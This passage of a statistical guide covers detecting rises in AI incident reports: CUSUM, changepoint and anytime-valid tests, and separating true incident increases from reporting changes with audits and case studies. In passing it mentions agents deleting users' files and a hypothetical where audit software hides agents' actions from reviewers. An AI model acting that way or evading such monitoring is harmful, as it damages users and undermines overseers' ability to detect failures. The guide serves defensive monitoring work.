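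Heidema and colleagues cite earlier advice to collect at least 200 baseline periods, which is almost four years of weekly counts. Few AI products stay the same for that long. Heidema and colleagues instead raise the limit enough to allow for uncertainty in the baseline. In a test on chikungunya infections among returning travellers, a version of this method that also used expert knowledge of the disease caught nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. A rolling baseline also avoids the wait for a long stable period, but Helm and colleagues found that it can adjust to a slow deterioration and so miss it. They also found that a fixed baseline flags harmless change.

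### Time between rare incidents

Weekly counts work poorly for severe incidents that produce one report every ten weeks, because nearly every week has a count of zero. Fang, Khoo and Lee (2013), in *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring*, describe charts that plot the gap between events and give an alarm when a gap is too short. If reports arrive independently at an average interval of 70 days, only 1 gap in 100 is shorter than 17 hours, so 17 hours could be the limit. The chart is still weak, because even if these incidents became ten times more frequent, only about 10 per cent of gaps would be short enough to give an alarm.

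Fang and colleagues also describe a version that waits for several events and plots the total time they took. Four reports normally take 280 days, and the total falls below 58 days only 1 per cent of the time. After a tenfold rise, 96 per cent of groups of four would fall below that limit, and each group would take about four weeks. After a doubling, only 9 per cent would fall below it, and each group would take 20 weeks. A chart based only on reports of a rare type of incident can therefore take years to detect a doubling in its rate.

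The gap between incidents can be measured in sessions instead of days, which accounts for growing traffic. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, a paper on anaesthesia, describes the g chart, which counts cases between failures. The chart may show a change sooner than a monthly percentage because it doesn't reset each month.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over several weeks. The team chooses the baseline average L0 and the raised average L1 that it most wants to catch. These give a reference value

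k = (L1 − L0) / (ln L1 − ln L0)

and each week the team calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this week's reports − k)

For detecting a doubling from 20 to 40 reports a week, k is 20 / 0.693, or 28.9. A week with more than 28.9 reports is more probable under an average of 40 than under 20, so it raises the sum. A quieter week lowers the sum, but never below zero, so a long run of quiet weeks can't mask a later rise. In practice, k needn't be exact. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance*, a study of respiratory illness, used the same formula, rounded k to a whole number and took the alarm limit from a published table.

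Here is the chart on six invented weeks, with an alarm when the sum exceeds 5:

| Week | Reports | Reports − 28.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −10.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | −4.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 26 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 33 | 4.1 | 7.2 (alarm) |

No week reached 34 reports, so the control chart would not have raised an alarm. The CUSUM catches any week that the control chart would, because a single week with 34 reports raises the sum to 5.1, which is enough to trigger an alarm. It also catches runs of moderately high weeks. With independent reports, it gives a false alarm every 355 weeks on average, only slightly more often than the control chart. But clustering affects it just as badly. If the variance is four times the mean, the CUSUM gives a false alarm at least once every 13 weeks on average.

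This chart is slow to detect a rise much smaller than the one it is tuned to. At 25 reports a week, the sum falls by 3.9 in an average week, so the chart detects this rise only a little sooner than the control chart does. Tuning it to 25 instead gives k = 22.4. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a result that gives a safe limit without simulation. If the alarm sounds only when the likelihood ratio reaches 370, false alarms come at least 370 weeks apart on average. For the chart tuned to 25, that means a limit of 26.5, and the chart detects a rise to 25 in about 11 weeks. This rule can be very cautious. For the chart tuned to 40, it gives a limit of 8.5 and a false alarm only about every 4,000 weeks.

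A team could instead test the total for the last four weeks, or some other fixed window. Ward and colleagues proved that for any such window, some CUSUM catches everything the window catches. They then developed an algorithm that covers every size of rise at once, so nobody has to choose L1.

Replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial allows for clustering. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that a negative binomial CUSUM gave fewer false alarms for a given sensitivity but tended to detect outbreaks more slowly. In *Lean back and wait for the alarm?*, a test on hospital infections, the negative binomial CUSUM found five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while the five other methods each found all seven.

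CUSUMs have also done poorly on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM detected deliberate drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule on a different score caught 11 and 16, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In another experiment in the paper, performance began to fall at the first turn, so the decline was already part of the baseline. These tests followed single conversations rather than weekly reports, but a limit tuned on one model version could fail on the next for the same reasons.

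### Bayesian changepoint detection

A CUSUM gives an alarm, whereas Bayesian online changepoint detection gives a probability that the rate has changed and an estimate of the new one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a separate estimate for every possible run length, meaning the time since the last change. The user must choose a hazard rate, which is the chance of a change in any period, and a prior for the rate after a change. Each week, the algorithm goes through these steps:

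1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new count is, using only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply each run's probability by the result and rescale, so that the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Update each run's gamma distribution with the new count.
4. Move a share of the probability, equal to the hazard rate, to a new run that starts next week.

In one example, Adams and MacKay apply this to weekly counts from 1851 to 1962 of coal-mining explosions that killed at least ten men. They assume that the rate of explosions changes once every 1,000 weeks on average.

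Suppose the developer expects a change every 100 weeks and uses the wide Gamma(2, 0.1) from the previous section as its prior for the new rate. Before week eleven, the probability that the ten-week run has ended is 1 per cent. After 60 reports arrive that week, the odds of a change are about 2 million to 1, and the estimated average is 56 reports a week. But the algorithm assumes that counts within a run are independent given their shared rate. If the old run's counts follow the negative binomial with a variance of 80, the probability of a change is about 12 per cent.

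A smaller rise takes longer to detect. If reports go up to exactly 30 a week and stay there, the probability of a change is 2 per cent after one week, 18 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five. The CUSUM tuned to 40 would also raise an alarm in the fifth week, and the control chart would never raise one. Changepoint detection doesn't require a guess about the size of the rise, but its result depends on the hazard rate, which ten weeks of data are too few to estimate. It also assumes that changes are abrupt, so a slow drift may appear as several small breaks or none.

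### Checking many counts, many times

False alarms add up when a team has many charts, even if each chart produces only one every seven years on average. Suppose the developer tracks 20 kinds of incident in each of ten products, and all 200 series behave like the running example. If reports are independent and the alarm is set at 34, the developer should expect about 28 false alarms a year. If the variance is instead four times the mean, it should expect about 16 a week.

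The same thing happens in public health. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested algorithms on 959 disease series and found that one established algorithm typically gave about twice as many false positives as two others that allow for overdispersion. Series with low counts had the lowest false-positive rates, but there were so many of them that they produced the most false positives in total.

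False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, sorts the week's p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

(i / number of series) × the false share the team will accept

It then flags every series up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. With 200 series and an accepted share of 10 per cent, the thresholds start at 0.0005 and rise in steps of 0.0005. If the smallest p-values are 0.00002, 0.0003, 0.0011 and 0.004, and no later one falls below its threshold, the team investigates three series. In weeks when nothing has changed, the procedure raises at least one false flag up to 10 per cent of the time, or in up to about five weeks a year. The procedure can't correct p-values that are too small because someone ignored clustering.

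Testing one series repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a team retests the accumulated data every week with an ordinary two-sided 5 per cent test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks is about 32 per cent. A common remedy is an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate however often the team looks and whenever it stops. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that multiplies likelihood ratios together as data arrive. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent.

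This guarantee makes a simple test slow to detect a rise if the test has been running for a long time. When the developer compares an average of 40 with one of 20, an ordinary week with 20 reports multiplies the product by 0.002. After ten such weeks, 60 reports in week eleven still leave the product far below 1. Zhou and colleagues use e-detectors, which start a new test every week and combine the results. Taking the largest product gives the CUSUM, and adding all the products gives another classical method, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Restarting weakens the guarantee, in that an e-detector will eventually give a false alarm, but the average wait for one stays above the chosen length.

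Zhou and colleagues' monitors take text or images as input and learn what has changed as data arrive, so users don't have to define a category for each possible problem. On three sets of real data, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected changes sooner than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level. Their guarantee becomes exact only as the baseline sample grows, although 30 baseline observations were enough in the experiments.

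Some anytime-valid tests also work without independence, but this doesn't fully solve the problem of clustering. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives such a test for AI tasks that either do or don't end in a safety event. The test requires that the chance of an event on the next task never exceeds the baseline, whatever happened on earlier tasks. A shared fault breaks that condition because one failure then makes the next more likely. The team can either set the baseline high enough to cover such faults, which makes the test less sensitive, or accept that each one will set off the alarm.

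### What an alarm cannot identify

Every method here takes the count of reports as its input, so none can distinguish a tripled incident rate from a tripled reporting probability. In public health, according to *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023), a statistical aberration is treated as a sign of an outbreak only if further investigation shows that it matters. Xie likewise treats an alarm as a reason to start an audit or a human review, or to suspend a feature.

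A chart that shows no change is just as ambiguous. If incidents doubled to 160 a week while a redesigned form halved the reporting probability to one in eight, the developer would still expect 20 reports a week, and none of these charts would show a change.

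## Telling a higher incident rate from a change in reporting

The 60 reports in week eleven fit two explanations equally well: 240 incidents with a 25 per cent chance of being reported, or 80 incidents with a 75 per cent chance. This is because a count measures only the number of incidents multiplied by the reporting probability. Waiting for more weeks doesn't help, since each new count measures the same product.

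Modelling the clusters doesn't help either. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, show that negative binomial counts have the same problem as Poisson counts. Solving it would take outside information, either some counts known to be complete or an informative prior for the reporting probability. They study tuberculosis in Brazil, where the World Health Organization estimated that the authorities detected 91 per cent of cases in 2012 and 84 per cent in 2013. That change alone would lower recorded cases by about 8 per cent.

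If incidents lead to further incidents, the pattern of counts from week to week may give a clue to the reporting probability. Suppose each incident has an 80 per cent chance of causing another the following week, and new incidents also arise at random. Complete counts would then have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks and 0.64 between weeks two apart. If each incident had a one in four chance of being reported, the correlations in the reported counts would be only 0.2 and 0.16. Squaring 0.2 and dividing by 0.16 gives 0.25, the reporting probability.

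This works only if each week's incidents depend only on the previous week's. *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) points out that without such an assumption, the reporting probability is no longer identifiable. If incidents also depend on earlier weeks, complete counts can have the same correlations of 0.2 and 0.16. Either way, with ten weeks of data, the chance error in each correlation would be about 0.3.

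If each incident is known to have a one-in-four chance of being reported, multiplying the developer's reports by four estimates how many incidents occurred, but not how far one incident leads to another. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulated 200 counts in which each depended on the one before, kept 40 per cent of the events, and divided the remaining counts by 0.4. The corrected counts still understated how strongly one period's events affected the next.

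### The limit on better reporting

Better reporting can raise the developer's average at most fourfold, from 20 to 80, because a reporting probability can't exceed 100 per cent. That increase is enough to explain all of week eleven's rise.

The same limit gives a range for the number of incidents. If staff have confirmed 60 separate incidents, at least 60 occurred. If at least one in four incidents is still reported, at most about 240 occurred. The incident rate is then between 6 and 24 per 100,000 sessions, which is anywhere from a quarter lower than before to three times as high.

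Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, prefer ranges of this kind for quantities that the data can't identify, and doubt that just putting a prior on such a quantity solves the problem. The range still depends on the earlier audit. If the true baseline reporting probability were 40 per cent, an ordinary week would have 50 incidents, so better reporting could raise the average to at most 50 reports.

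### Three explanations and an audit

To get from a range to a probability, the developer needs a prior probability for each explanation. Suppose it gives 95 per cent to no change, 4 per cent to a tripled incident rate and 1 per cent to a tripled reporting probability. The table shows how these probabilities change after the count, and then after a random audit of 50,000 sessions from week eleven finds 5 incidents.

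| Explanation | Before | Chance of exactly 60 reports | After the count | Chance of 5 incidents in the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95% | 3 in 10 trillion | almost 0 | 0.156 | almost 0 |
| Tripled incident rate | 4% | 0.051 | 80% | 0.013 | 25% |
| Tripled reporting | 1% | 0.051 | 20% | 0.156 | 75% |

The count eliminates "no change" and leaves the odds between the other two explanations at 4 to 1, the same as before the reports came in. All of the apparent support for a tripled incident rate comes from the prior. A colleague who initially gave each of those two explanations 2.5 per cent would give each 50 per cent after seeing the same 60 reports.

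The audit can distinguish a higher incident rate from a change in reporting because it finds incidents whether or not anybody reported them. If the incident rate tripled to 24 per 100,000, the developer should expect 12 incidents in 50,000 sessions. If only reporting changed, the rate is still 8 per 100,000 and the developer should expect 4. Finding 5 incidents is about 12 times as probable if only reporting changed as it is if the rate tripled. Multiplying this likelihood ratio by prior odds of 1 to 4 for the reporting change gives odds of about 3 to 1, or a probability of about 75 per cent.

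Each additional incident would have divided those odds by three. The probability of a reporting change would have been 51 per cent with 6 incidents instead of 5, and 25 per cent with 7. One borderline transcript can therefore turn a fairly clear result into roughly even odds, so reviewers should agree on what counts as an incident before they start.

The table also assumes that reports arrive independently. If their variance is four times their mean, 60 reports are only about 200 times more probable under a tripled average than under an unchanged one, and the probability of "no change" is still about 9 per cent after the count. The audit then raises that probability to 26 per cent, because "no change" and "tripled reporting" both predict 4 incidents. An audit of this kind measures the incident rate, so its result can't distinguish better reporting from a chance excess of reports.

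#### The frequentist reading

A frequentist would test each explanation separately. If the incident rate had tripled, the team would expect 12 incidents, and the probability of finding 5 or fewer would be 0.02, which is evidence against a tripled rate. If the rate had not changed, the team would expect 4, and the probability of finding 5 or more would be 0.37, so the result would be unsurprising. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the incident rate runs from 3.2 to 23.3 per 100,000, which only just excludes the tripled rate of 24.

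With the developer's priors, the probability that the incident rate tripled is 25 per cent, about 12 times the p-value of 0.02. The p-value is calculated without the developer's initial belief that a tripled rate was four times as likely as tripled reporting.

#### When both factors moved

The incident rate and the reporting probability may both have risen. If each rose by 73 per cent, the average is also about 60 reports, and the audit should find about 7 incidents. Finding 5 is nearly as probable under this mixed explanation as under tripled reporting (0.130 against 0.156). If the developer had given the mixed explanation a prior of 1 per cent, taken from "no change", then after the audit tripled reporting would have 46 per cent, the mixed explanation 39 per cent and a tripled incident rate 15 per cent. The table's 75 per cent for tripled reporting was correct only if no explanation other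 than the three listed was possible.

A team can estimate the incident rate and the reporting probability directly instead of using the list. Five incidents in an audit of 50,000 sessions imply about 100 in the whole week, so 60 confirmed reports imply a reporting probability of about 60 per cent. But the audit's interval, combined with the 60 confirmed incidents, allows anywhere from 60 to 233 incidents, and therefore a reporting probability anywhere from 26 to 100 per cent.

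Staff can narrow this down by checking how many of the five audited incidents already had reports. Finding reports for four of the five is 27 times more probable if the reporting probability is three quarters than if it is one quarter. In the three-way comparison, that would raise the probability of the reporting change from 75 to 99 per cent. If only one of the five had a report, the same factor would instead favour a tripled incident rate and return its probability to 90 per cent. Staff should wait for late reports to arrive before making this check, or the reporting probability will look too low.

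#### How an audit can mislead

If staff sample week twelve for the audit because its logs are easier to get, they may miss a fault that lasted one week. If affected users delete their sessions, the sample will contain too few incidents. Reading 50,000 sessions at 100 an hour also takes 500 hours. The developer's grader could reduce the reading to between 50 and 60 flagged sessions, but it misses one incident in five, so the team should then expect 3.2 or 9.6 incidents instead of 4 or 12. The team can't use the grader if a change to it might explain the rise.

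### How unlikely explanations come back

The count of 60 reports raised the probability of tripled reporting from 1 to 20 per cent, although it is no better evidence for tripled reporting than for a tripled incident rate. Jaynes uses a reported telepathy experiment to explain why this happens, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* of *Probability Theory*. A woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. Chance alone would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. These data are around 10^136 times more probable if she could guess 25 per cent of the cards correctly than if she was guessing at random.

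Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at one in ten billion. A factor of 10^136 in favor of telepathy over chance would overwhelm that prior, but the result didn't convince him because it had other possible explanations. Someone might have made recording errors, left out the subject's bad days or failed to notice a small mirror. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the innocent ones. He considered each more probable than telepathy beforehand, and each would produce the reported score about as easily. A more extreme score therefore makes him more confident that something was wrong with the experiment.

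Another section, *Multiple hypothesis testing*, shows the change step by step. An inspector believes that either one sixth or one third of the parts in a box are defective, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the machine is broken and makes 99 per cent of them defective. As the inspector draws one bad part after another, the evidence first favours one third. After ten bad parts, a broken machine is a serious possibility, and after eleven it is more likely than not. Until then, leaving out that possibility would have made no noticeable difference.

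The same could happen with the developer's audit. Suppose staff find no incidents in 50,000 sessions. This result is about 3,000 times more probable under tripled reporting than under a tripled incident rate, so the three-way comparison gives tripled reporting a probability of 99.9 per cent. But tripled reporting predicts 4 incidents, so the chance of finding none would be only 2 per cent. If the developer had initially allowed a one-in-1,000 chance that the audit software was hiding the agents' actions from reviewers, the probability of that would now be 21 per cent. The probability of tripled reporting would fall to 83 per cent, because a broken audit gives no reason to move from the original odds of 4 to 1.

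More data of the same kind don't remove a doubt like this. Jaynes met it when he and a colleague claimed that a new method of analysing signals improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers came to believe the claim after the two gave away their programs, which let doubters test the method on their own data. A developer could likewise give an outside reviewer the raw sessions, along with a few known incidents so the reviewer can check that the software displays them.

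### One model or a check on the model

Jaynes deals with a neglected explanation by adding it to the list of possible explanations. Statisticians disagree about whether this is enough, because the real cause may be something nobody thought to add. In the calculator-hacking forecast, for example, most of the gap between forecast and outcome came from the simulated environment, which a list of changes in model behaviour and user reporting would have left out.

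The textbook author Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, takes the opposing view that anyone willing to consider a model outside the list should add it and recalculate, which leaves no role for testing the list as a whole. *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A* (Loredo, 1990) likewise argues that Bayesian theory gives unique and demonstrably optimal solutions to well-posed problems. The dispute is mostly over problems that are not well posed, where nobody can write down every possible answer.

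The statistician George Box argued in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) that learning from data takes two activities, estimation and criticism. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, divides a model, meaning the prior together with the likelihood, into two matching parts:

probability of the rate and the data = probability of the rate given the data × probability of the data

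The posterior is the probability of the rate given the data, and it gives the estimate. The probability of the data themselves is called the predictive distribution. A team can calculate it for every possible count before the week begins, then see whether the model could plausibly have produced the actual count. According to Box, the posterior cannot show whether the model is adequate, because it takes the model as given. Bailey and Box (1980) conclude in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* that a posterior is appropriate only after such a check has failed to discredit the model.

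The week-eleven data support Box on this point. Updating the ten-week prior with that week's 60 reports gave an estimate of 23.6 a week, with no sign of a problem. But under the same prior's predictive distribution, the probability of 60 or more reports was about 1 in 80 billion. A team that checked this probability would have stopped before using the estimate.

#### Why "something else" is hard to include

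A Bayesian could try to cover unknown failures with an entry for "something else". Gelman and Shalizi reply that the entry needs a likelihood and can change the result substantially, so adding it is more than a small technical fix. Suppose the developer gives "something else" a prior of 1 per cent, taken from "no change". After 60 reports, its probability is 0.4 per cent if it treats every count from 0 to 999 as equally likely, and about 9 per cent if the range is 40 to 80. Nobody has a good reason to prefer either range, and neither can be used to predict how many incidents the audit should find.

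Without such an entry, the posterior moves towards whichever explanation on the list comes closest to the data, even if all of them are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi describe a case from research on American elections. The usual model assumed that redrawing a state's electoral districts shifts one party's advantage by a constant amount. When the researchers plotted the data, they found that redistricting mainly moved either party's advantage towards zero. They had no rival model until the graph showed that the original one didn't fit.

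#### What a check can't do

The same method does poorly on the developer's main question, which is whether incidents or reporting increased. If the team fits a tripled incident rate to week eleven and simulates new weeks from it, it typically gets about 60 reports. It gets the same result with tripled reporting, so both explanations pass the check and would pass it every week.

Some Bayesians object more generally that these checks are weak because they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Gelman replies in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that a weak check is one that tests an aspect of the data the model fits almost automatically. This is a fair defence, but it means the developer has to test something the fit did not use. *All Models Are False* quotes the statistician Cox's principle that analysts should use one part of the information in the data to estimate the unknowns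 and the other to test the model. For Poisson counts, the developer can estimate the average from the weekly total and test the model against how that total divides among the seven days.

Suppose 45 of the 60 reports arrived on Tuesday. If use is even across the week and reports are independent, only about one simulated week in 900 has a day with 20 or more reports. Neither a tripled incident rate nor tripled reporting, as the team has modelled them, fits this pattern. The three-way comparison would still give 80 and 20 per cent after the count, because it uses only the total. The check doesn't identify the cause, so someone has to read Tuesday's reports. They may come from one faulty template or from a news story, and the team can then add that explanation to its model.

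Adding every imaginable failure to the model from the start also causes a problem, because the data may not distinguish between them. Leonard (2021), in *5 enigmatic eighties*, recalls a maxim of the Bayesian statisticians Savage and Lindley that a model should be "as big as an elephant". He says many economists followed it but could not identify all their models' parameters from limited data. Similarly, if ten explanations all predict 60 reports, observing 60 reports leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as it would with two.

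Approaches that use model checks also have gaps. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman acknowledges his philosophy of testing Bayesian models is underdeveloped. French (2026), in *Bayesian Statistics A DA Perspective*, argues that all statisticians, Bayesian or not, leave out some of the uncertainties they should address.

In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Box accepts that Bayesian methods can help judge the relative plausibility of several models, while Gelman and Shalizi accept that probabilities for models can be useful if nobody takes them too seriously. The developer does better to check the model first, since the 75 per cent is worth calculating only for explanations that could have produced the data. But a check can't replace the comparison, because the two leading explanations predict the same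 count.

### Other evidence that separates the explanations

The developer needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently. The table gives examples, and its numbers depend on assumptions described below.

| Evidence | If the incident rate tripled | If reporting tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seeded incidents | 2 or 3 found | 7 or 8 found |
| Old grader run on week eleven | 60 incidents | 20 incidents |
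| Reports of severe incidents | 18 | at most about 8 |
| Extra reports of the same incidents | 9 | 51 |
| Share of reports within a week of the incident | unchanged | often higher |
| Reports in a comparison category | unchanged | tripled |

#### Seeded incidents

A team can measure the reporting probability by placing known incidents among the sessions and counting how many its detectors find. With ten such incidents, it should expect to find 2.5 at the old probability and 7.5 at the tripled one. Finding 7 is 81 times as probable at the tripled probability as at the old one, which is stronger evidence than the audit of 50,000 sessions gave. The test needs few sessions because the team already knows where the incidents are.

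Staged incidents may differ from real ones. If staff copy them from old reports, they will choose the kind that people already notice, and the measured probability of reporting will be too high. A staged transcript can test a grader or the review desk, but it has no real user who might complain. An employee can play the user, but one who knows about the test will look harder than a customer would. If a team stages the same kinds of incident every week, comparing week eleven with earlier weeks removes some of this bias. The team also has to remove the staged incidents from the count afterwards.

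#### Re-scoring stored sessions

If the team switched to a new grader in week eleven, it can run both graders on stored sessions from weeks ten and eleven and have staff check the flags. Suppose, for simplicity, that all reports come from graders. If the new grader caused the rise, it will find about 60 incidents in each week, and the old grader will find about 20 in each. If incidents tripled and the graders are equally good, both will find about 20 in week ten and about 60 in week eleven.

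The method can also separate the two causes when both contribute to a rise. If the old grader finds 30 incidents in week eleven and the new one finds 60, the incident rate rose by half and the change of grader then doubled the count. The developer will need that factor of two, called the link factor, if it rebuilds its baseline.

Re-scoring goes wrong if the stored sessions lack something the new grader needs, such as a record of the files an agent deleted. The new grader will then miss incidents in week ten, and the team will see a rise in the incident rate that did not happen. The same error occurs if engineers tuned the new grader on incidents from week eleven. The old grader may also have changed if it runs on an outside company's model that has since been updated. Re-scoring can't test for a change in how often users report incidents.

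#### Severity and reporting channel

Better reporting has the least effect on incidents that people already report almost every time. Suppose 8 of the developer's usual 80 incidents are severe, and people report 6 of those 8 but only 14 of the 72 mild ones. If the incident rate triples for both kinds, the developer should expect 18 severe reports and 42 mild ones. Better reporting alone can raise the average number of severe reports only from 6 to 8. If staff count 17 severe reports, better reporting is a poor explanation, since the probability of 17 or more is about 0.004 when the average is 8.

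A small number of severe reports is less informative. A new model might cause many more mild incidents without becoming more dangerous, and that increase would look like better reporting. Reviewers may also start labeling more incidents as severe after a bad week.

The kinds of entry in a public database can change in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of instances of harm described in the AI Incident Database's entries on chatbots and self-harm. The estimate rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each covered many people or chatbots, one based on OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. The number of entries about individual people rose from two to six, and three of the other entries for 2025 described safety tests.

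The channel a report came through can also help distinguish the two. A new report button should increase users' reports but not graders' flags, while more incidents should normally increase both. But a news story about deleted files can prompt users, employees and journalists to report at the same time, so a rise in several channels doesn't prove that incidents increased. A real rise can also appear only in users' reports, if graders miss that kind of incident.

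#### Several reports of one incident

The developer merges duplicate reports before counting, but the duplicates contain information about the reporting probability. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* uses the first report to establish that an incident exists and the later ones to estimate how quickly people report it. That estimate must exclude the first report because an incident with no reports never enters the data.

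If different people report an incident independently, a one-quarter chance that an incident is reported at all implies an average of 0.29 reports per incident, and a three-quarters chance implies 1.39. The 60 incidents reported in week eleven should then have about 9 duplicate reports in total if the reporting probability is still one quarter, and about 51 if it has tripled to three quarters.

The difference is large, but the method works better for potholes than for private agent sessions, which often have only one witness. Reports also aren't always independent. One screenshot that spreads on social media may prompt 50 reports of the same incident, even if people report other incidents no more often than before.

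#### Delay

If only the incident rate has changed, reports should take as long to arrive as before. A new reporting button or a faster grader will often shorten the delay, and a backlog will lengthen it. But a sudden rise in incidents can make the delay look shorter when it hasn't changed.

In the earlier nowcasting example, half of all reports arrive in the week of the incident, so 10 of the 20 new reports in an ordinary week concern incidents from that week. If incidents suddenly triple, 40 reports arrive in the first week, and 30 of them concern that week's incidents. The share of quick reports rises from 50 to 75 per cent even though nobody is reporting any faster. The team can avoid mistaking this for faster reporting by waiting for the late reports and comparing complete weeks, sorted by the date of the incident. If the delays haven't changed, that is only weak evidence against better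 reporting, since more people may have started to report at the usual speed.

#### Comparison categories

A comparison category is a type of report that passes through the same channels but should not be affected by the suspected cause of a higher incident rate. The developer could use complaints about failed logins, which users send with the same button as reports of deleted files. If incident reports triple, the button is probably the reason if login complaints also triple, but probably not if they stay at 50 a week.

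When the comparison category rises by less than incident reports do, the team can estimate the change in the incident rate by dividing the growth factor for incident reports by the one for the comparison category. For example, if login complaints double to 100 while incident reports triple, the estimated incident rate rises by a factor of 1.5, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.05 to 2.15 if all the reports are independent.

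Dividing the reports in one category by those in a comparison category assumes that reporting changed equally for both. A news story about agents deleting files will encourage people to report deletions but not failed logins, so dividing deletion reports by login reports will make a change in reporting look like a change in the incident rate. Reports in the comparison category can also rise because of a separate problem. If the login system failed in week eleven, dividing by the extra complaints would hide a real rise in incidents. The developer should choose several comparison categories before seeing the new counts, so that no one can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

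#### Combining the evidence

Likelihood ratios from separate tests multiply if the tests' errors are independent. The audit's ratio of 12 and the seeded incidents' ratio of 81 together give about 1,000, which would turn the original odds of 4 to 1 in favor of a tripled incident rate into about 250 to 1 in favor of tripled reporting. Severity, channel and delay shouldn't count as three independent tests, because they all describe the same 60 reports. A batch of complaints from one unusual customer could change all three.

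## What sudden rises in reports turned out to be

In medicine and crime statistics, investigators have explained some sudden rises in reports, though it usually took them months or years. They relied on the kinds of evidence that the developer could gather about week eleven, such as the dates of events, their severity and a comparison group.

### Thyroxine tablets in New Zealand

About 70,000 New Zealanders take thyroxine, a hormone, because their thyroid makes too little of it. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, the only brand the government funded, changed the tablets' inactive ingredients, size and colour but not the hormone. The national centre for drug side effects had received 14 reports about thyroxine in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 over the next 18 months.

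The timing suggests that publicity caused the rise. According to bpac NZ, which advises New Zealand doctors on prescribing, the new tablets went out from July 2007 and the first report arrived that October. Only 43 reports had arrived by mid-June 2008, when the media took up patients' complaints. Another 419 arrived in the next seven weeks, raising the average from about 1 report a week to about 60.

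The regional figures fit this explanation. Auckland's media paid the story little attention, and the region produced 16 per cent of the reports with 31 per cent of the population. Three regions where local newspapers covered it heavily produced 41 per cent of the reports with 22 per cent of the population, which is 3.6 times as many reports per head as in Auckland for the same tablets. Complaints may also have led to some of the coverage, since a pharmacist in one of those regions was campaigning about the tablets and newspapers write about local complaints.

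Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after it (*Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*). The median number of side effects reported per day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. It rose from 12 to 15.5 after the third, which could easily be chance. After the second story, only reports of the symptoms mentioned in the broadcast rose significantly. It is hard to see how a fault in the tablets could produce that pattern.

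Reports peaked at 492 in September 2008 and fell to 21 in November, after officials announced that they were approving another brand. By April 2009 reports were almost back to the old level, although about 80 per cent of patients were taking the new Eltroxin that June. The patients who had reacted badly could have changed brands by then, which weakens the evidence that the new tablets did not cause the rise.

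#### Was there also a real effect?

Independent tests ordered by Medsafe, the medicines regulator, found that the new tablets contained the right ingredients and delivered the hormone as effectively as the old ones. But such tests compare group averages, and bpac NZ notes that up to 5 per cent of patients may get a stronger or weaker effect even from a product that passes. Five per cent of 70,000 people is 3,500, more than twice the number of reports. Some patients also improved when they stopped the tablets and relapsed when they started again. The 43 reports that arrived before the publicity were three times the total for the previous 30 years, although patients may have been quicker to blame tablets that looked unfamiliar.

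Dew therefore suggests instead that publicity may have prompted people to report real side effects, most of which doctors and patients leave unreported. A similar change of formula in Israel in 2011 gives this view some support. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* reports that health professionals there began hearing about side effects, mostly hormonal, before they knew the formula had changed. They couldn't have been looking for a fault in tablets they thought were the same as before.

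Publicity explains the size and timing of New Zealand's surge, though a smaller real effect in some patients is still plausible. The number of reports doesn't show how much of the surge came from better reporting of real side effects and how much from people blaming the tablets for unrelated symptoms. Publicity can also cause new symptoms in people who expect them (the nocebo effect). More people then do have symptoms, but a better tablet wouldn't prevent them.

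*Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes a similar case in France, where a reformulation of thyroxine in 2017 received wide media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 side effects that year, or 42 per cent of all those collected in the country.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

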